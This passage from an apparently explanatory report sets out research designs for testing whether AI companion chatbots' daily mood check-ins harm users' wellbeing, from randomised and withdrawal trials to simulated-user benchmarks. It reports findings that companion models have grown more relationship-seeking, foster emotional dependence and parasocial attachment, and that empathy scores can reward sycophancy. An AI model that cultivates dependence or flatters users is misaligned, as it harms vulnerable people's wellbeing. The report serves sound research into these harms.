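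Researchers should not adjust for how much people used the chatbot during the trial, because check-ins may change that too. In the March 2025 version of their paper, for example, Fang and colleagues held time spent on ChatGPT constant and found that people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything (P = 0.02). But the assigned topic had also affected time spent, which averaged 5.1 minutes a day for personal topics and 6.0 for free choice. In a later version, they reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The safest main analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored every check-in.

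### Looking for a harmed minority

An average can stay the same while some people get worse, so the trial should also count how many do. Scores vary from one questionnaire to the next even when nothing has changed. Researchers therefore call a decline reliable only if measurement error alone would rarely produce one so large. The usual threshold is:

1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

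Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurement error. On a wellbeing questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.85, a user's score would have to fall by about 21 points to count as a decline beyond measurement error.

Some people without check-ins would also get reliably worse, so researchers should compare the rates in the two groups. If 10% of people without check-ins got reliably worse, a trial with 1,570 people per group could detect a rise to about 13.2% among people with daily check-ins. That would be one extra person harmed for every 31 who received check-ins. Researchers should count reliable improvements in the same way, because check-ins might help more people than they harm.

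Kirk and colleagues made a similar calculation for dependence. They found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, since their ratings go up and down, so the 23% is not the share who became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern. When the warmer versions also discussed emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

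The trial could also test whether certain people are at greater risk. Research on rumination and happiness suggests that these may include people who already brood a lot and people who worry about being happy enough. Researchers should name these subgroups before they see any results, so that they don't pick out chance differences afterwards. The quarter of participants who brooded most would include about 390 people for each check-in schedule, just enough to detect an SMD of 0.2 between schedules.

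A trial that might harm people also needs rules for stopping early. An independent committee could compare the groups every month or two and end the daily check-ins if they were clearly harming users. These early comparisons would need a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, because five comparisons at 5% would give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm even if check-ins had no effect.

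Participants also need protection. The last question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone has to read every group's answers promptly and follow up. Anyone should be able to turn off their check-ins and stay in the study. Their results should still be included, because they are the users most likely to have been harmed.

### Randomising each message, or taking check-ins away

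A long trial can show whether daily check-ins are harmful overall, but it provides little evidence about when to send one. In a micro-randomised trial, software makes a new random choice for each person at each opportunity. For example, it might randomly select every afternoon whether a user gets a check-in that evening. With 300 users over 60 days, it would make 18,000 choices, and researchers could compare each user's evenings with and without a check-in.

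Researchers testing mood check-ins would need a separate measure of their effects. On one in five mornings, chosen at random, another app could ask users how much they had dwelt on their problems the night before. It would ask equally often after evenings with and without a check-in, and the trial would collect up to 3,600 answers. If check-ins increased brooding only after bad days, a company could stop sending them on those days.

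This design can't detect harm that builds up over months, because every user has some evenings with check-ins and some without. Monday's check-in could also affect how the user feels on Tuesday, which would make the two kinds of evening look more alike than they are.

A withdrawal trial takes people who already receive check-ins and stops the check-ins for a randomly chosen half. Researchers could run one after the six-month trial with the 1,570 people who had daily check-ins, and could detect a standardized mean difference as small as about 0.14. If wellbeing rose in those whose check-ins stopped, the check-ins had probably been lowering it.

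A fall in wellbeing after the check-ins stopped would be harder to interpret, because the check-ins might have been helping or people might just miss them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at ending conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI. Researchers would therefore have to follow people for a couple of months afterward. By then, the effect of simply missing the check-ins should have faded.

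### Tests without users

Researchers can use benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models, to examine a chatbot's replies before anyone uses it. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same 100 prompts and had another AI model score how relationship-seeking each reply was. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

More recent benchmarks test chatbots over whole conversations, with a language model playing the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives each simulated user a mental health vulnerability and an aim to pursue without stating it. Among other risks, it scores whether the chatbot encourages or allows unhealthy emotional dependence. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models reinforce parasocial behaviour, in which people treat a one-sided relationship as if it were mutual.

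*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to make the simulated user more lifelike. Before each message, the simulator plans its next move from the chatbot's last reply. It writes briefly, reveals personal details gradually and makes small changes to its typing. Five of the project's own experts rated its realism without knowing which models were involved. Their ratings provide some check on the simulation, but real companion users would be better judges of whether it resembles them.

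A pleasant tone can also inflate a benchmark score. *CompanionBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, separates the warmth of a reply from its substance. It argues that a single empathy score rewards sycophancy, even though a good companion sometimes has to challenge the user. It also warns that an AI judge may favour models from its own family.

Developers can use benchmarks to catch obvious faults with little effort. They could simulate a user who reports a bad Monday, then check whether the companion brings up the bad mood again on Thursday or asks about a plan. They could also count how many more questions the companion asks after the user says they feel fine.

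Benchmarks that use simulated users measure only how a chatbot behaves. A simulated user has no sleep, friendships or wellbeing for a conversation to affect, and a short simulation cannot show how a person would feel about the two-hundredth check-in. Researchers have to study the effects on people separately.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial of five increasingly relationship-seeking versions of an AI, people grew most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version, not the most extreme one. A benchmark that treated more of this behaviour as more dangerous would have ranked those two versions in the wrong order. Developers could test a benchmark by scoring several versions of a companion and then checking in a trial whether the scores predict users' wellbeing.

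### Access to company data

Researchers can build their own chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did with an openly available model, but it may differ from the companions people use. Testing a commercial companion's check-ins properly requires the company to assign them at random and record which messages each user received. Researchers also need to know when the company changes its model. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal updates, so they could not tell whether changes to the chatbots during the year had affected their participants.

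OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab included the four-week trial, the automated analysis of conversations, and Phang and colleagues' survey of over 4,000 users. Few outside researchers could do this without the company's help. But a company that controls the data can also decide which questions researchers can study.

Researchers could run a check-in trial without access to users' conversations. The company could give them a code for each participant, the participant's group, and the times of messages and sessions. The researchers would collect the questionnaires themselves and use the codes to match them to the company's data. To limit the company's influence, they could publish their analysis plan in advance and secure the right to publish the results, whatever they are.

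Some groups are starting to organise such work. Fairplay (2026), an American children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining the new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition later dropped "Harms" from its name and held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026).

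According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research. Mental illness, relationships, emotion regulation and dependence relate directly to check-ins. The other three are thinking and learning, how people come to know things, and child development. Participants also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review they would keep updating.

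The coalition includes campaigning organisations, and its literature review describes itself as bridging research and advocacy, so its researchers have particular reason to choose their outcome measures in advance and to look for benefits as carefully as for harms. The agenda does not single out check-ins, but shared infrastructure could make a trial of them more affordable. Suppose four companies each ran a trial with 390 people per group and used the same questionnaires. If check-ins had similar effects in all four products, the combined results could detect an effect about as small as a single trial with 1,570 people per group could.
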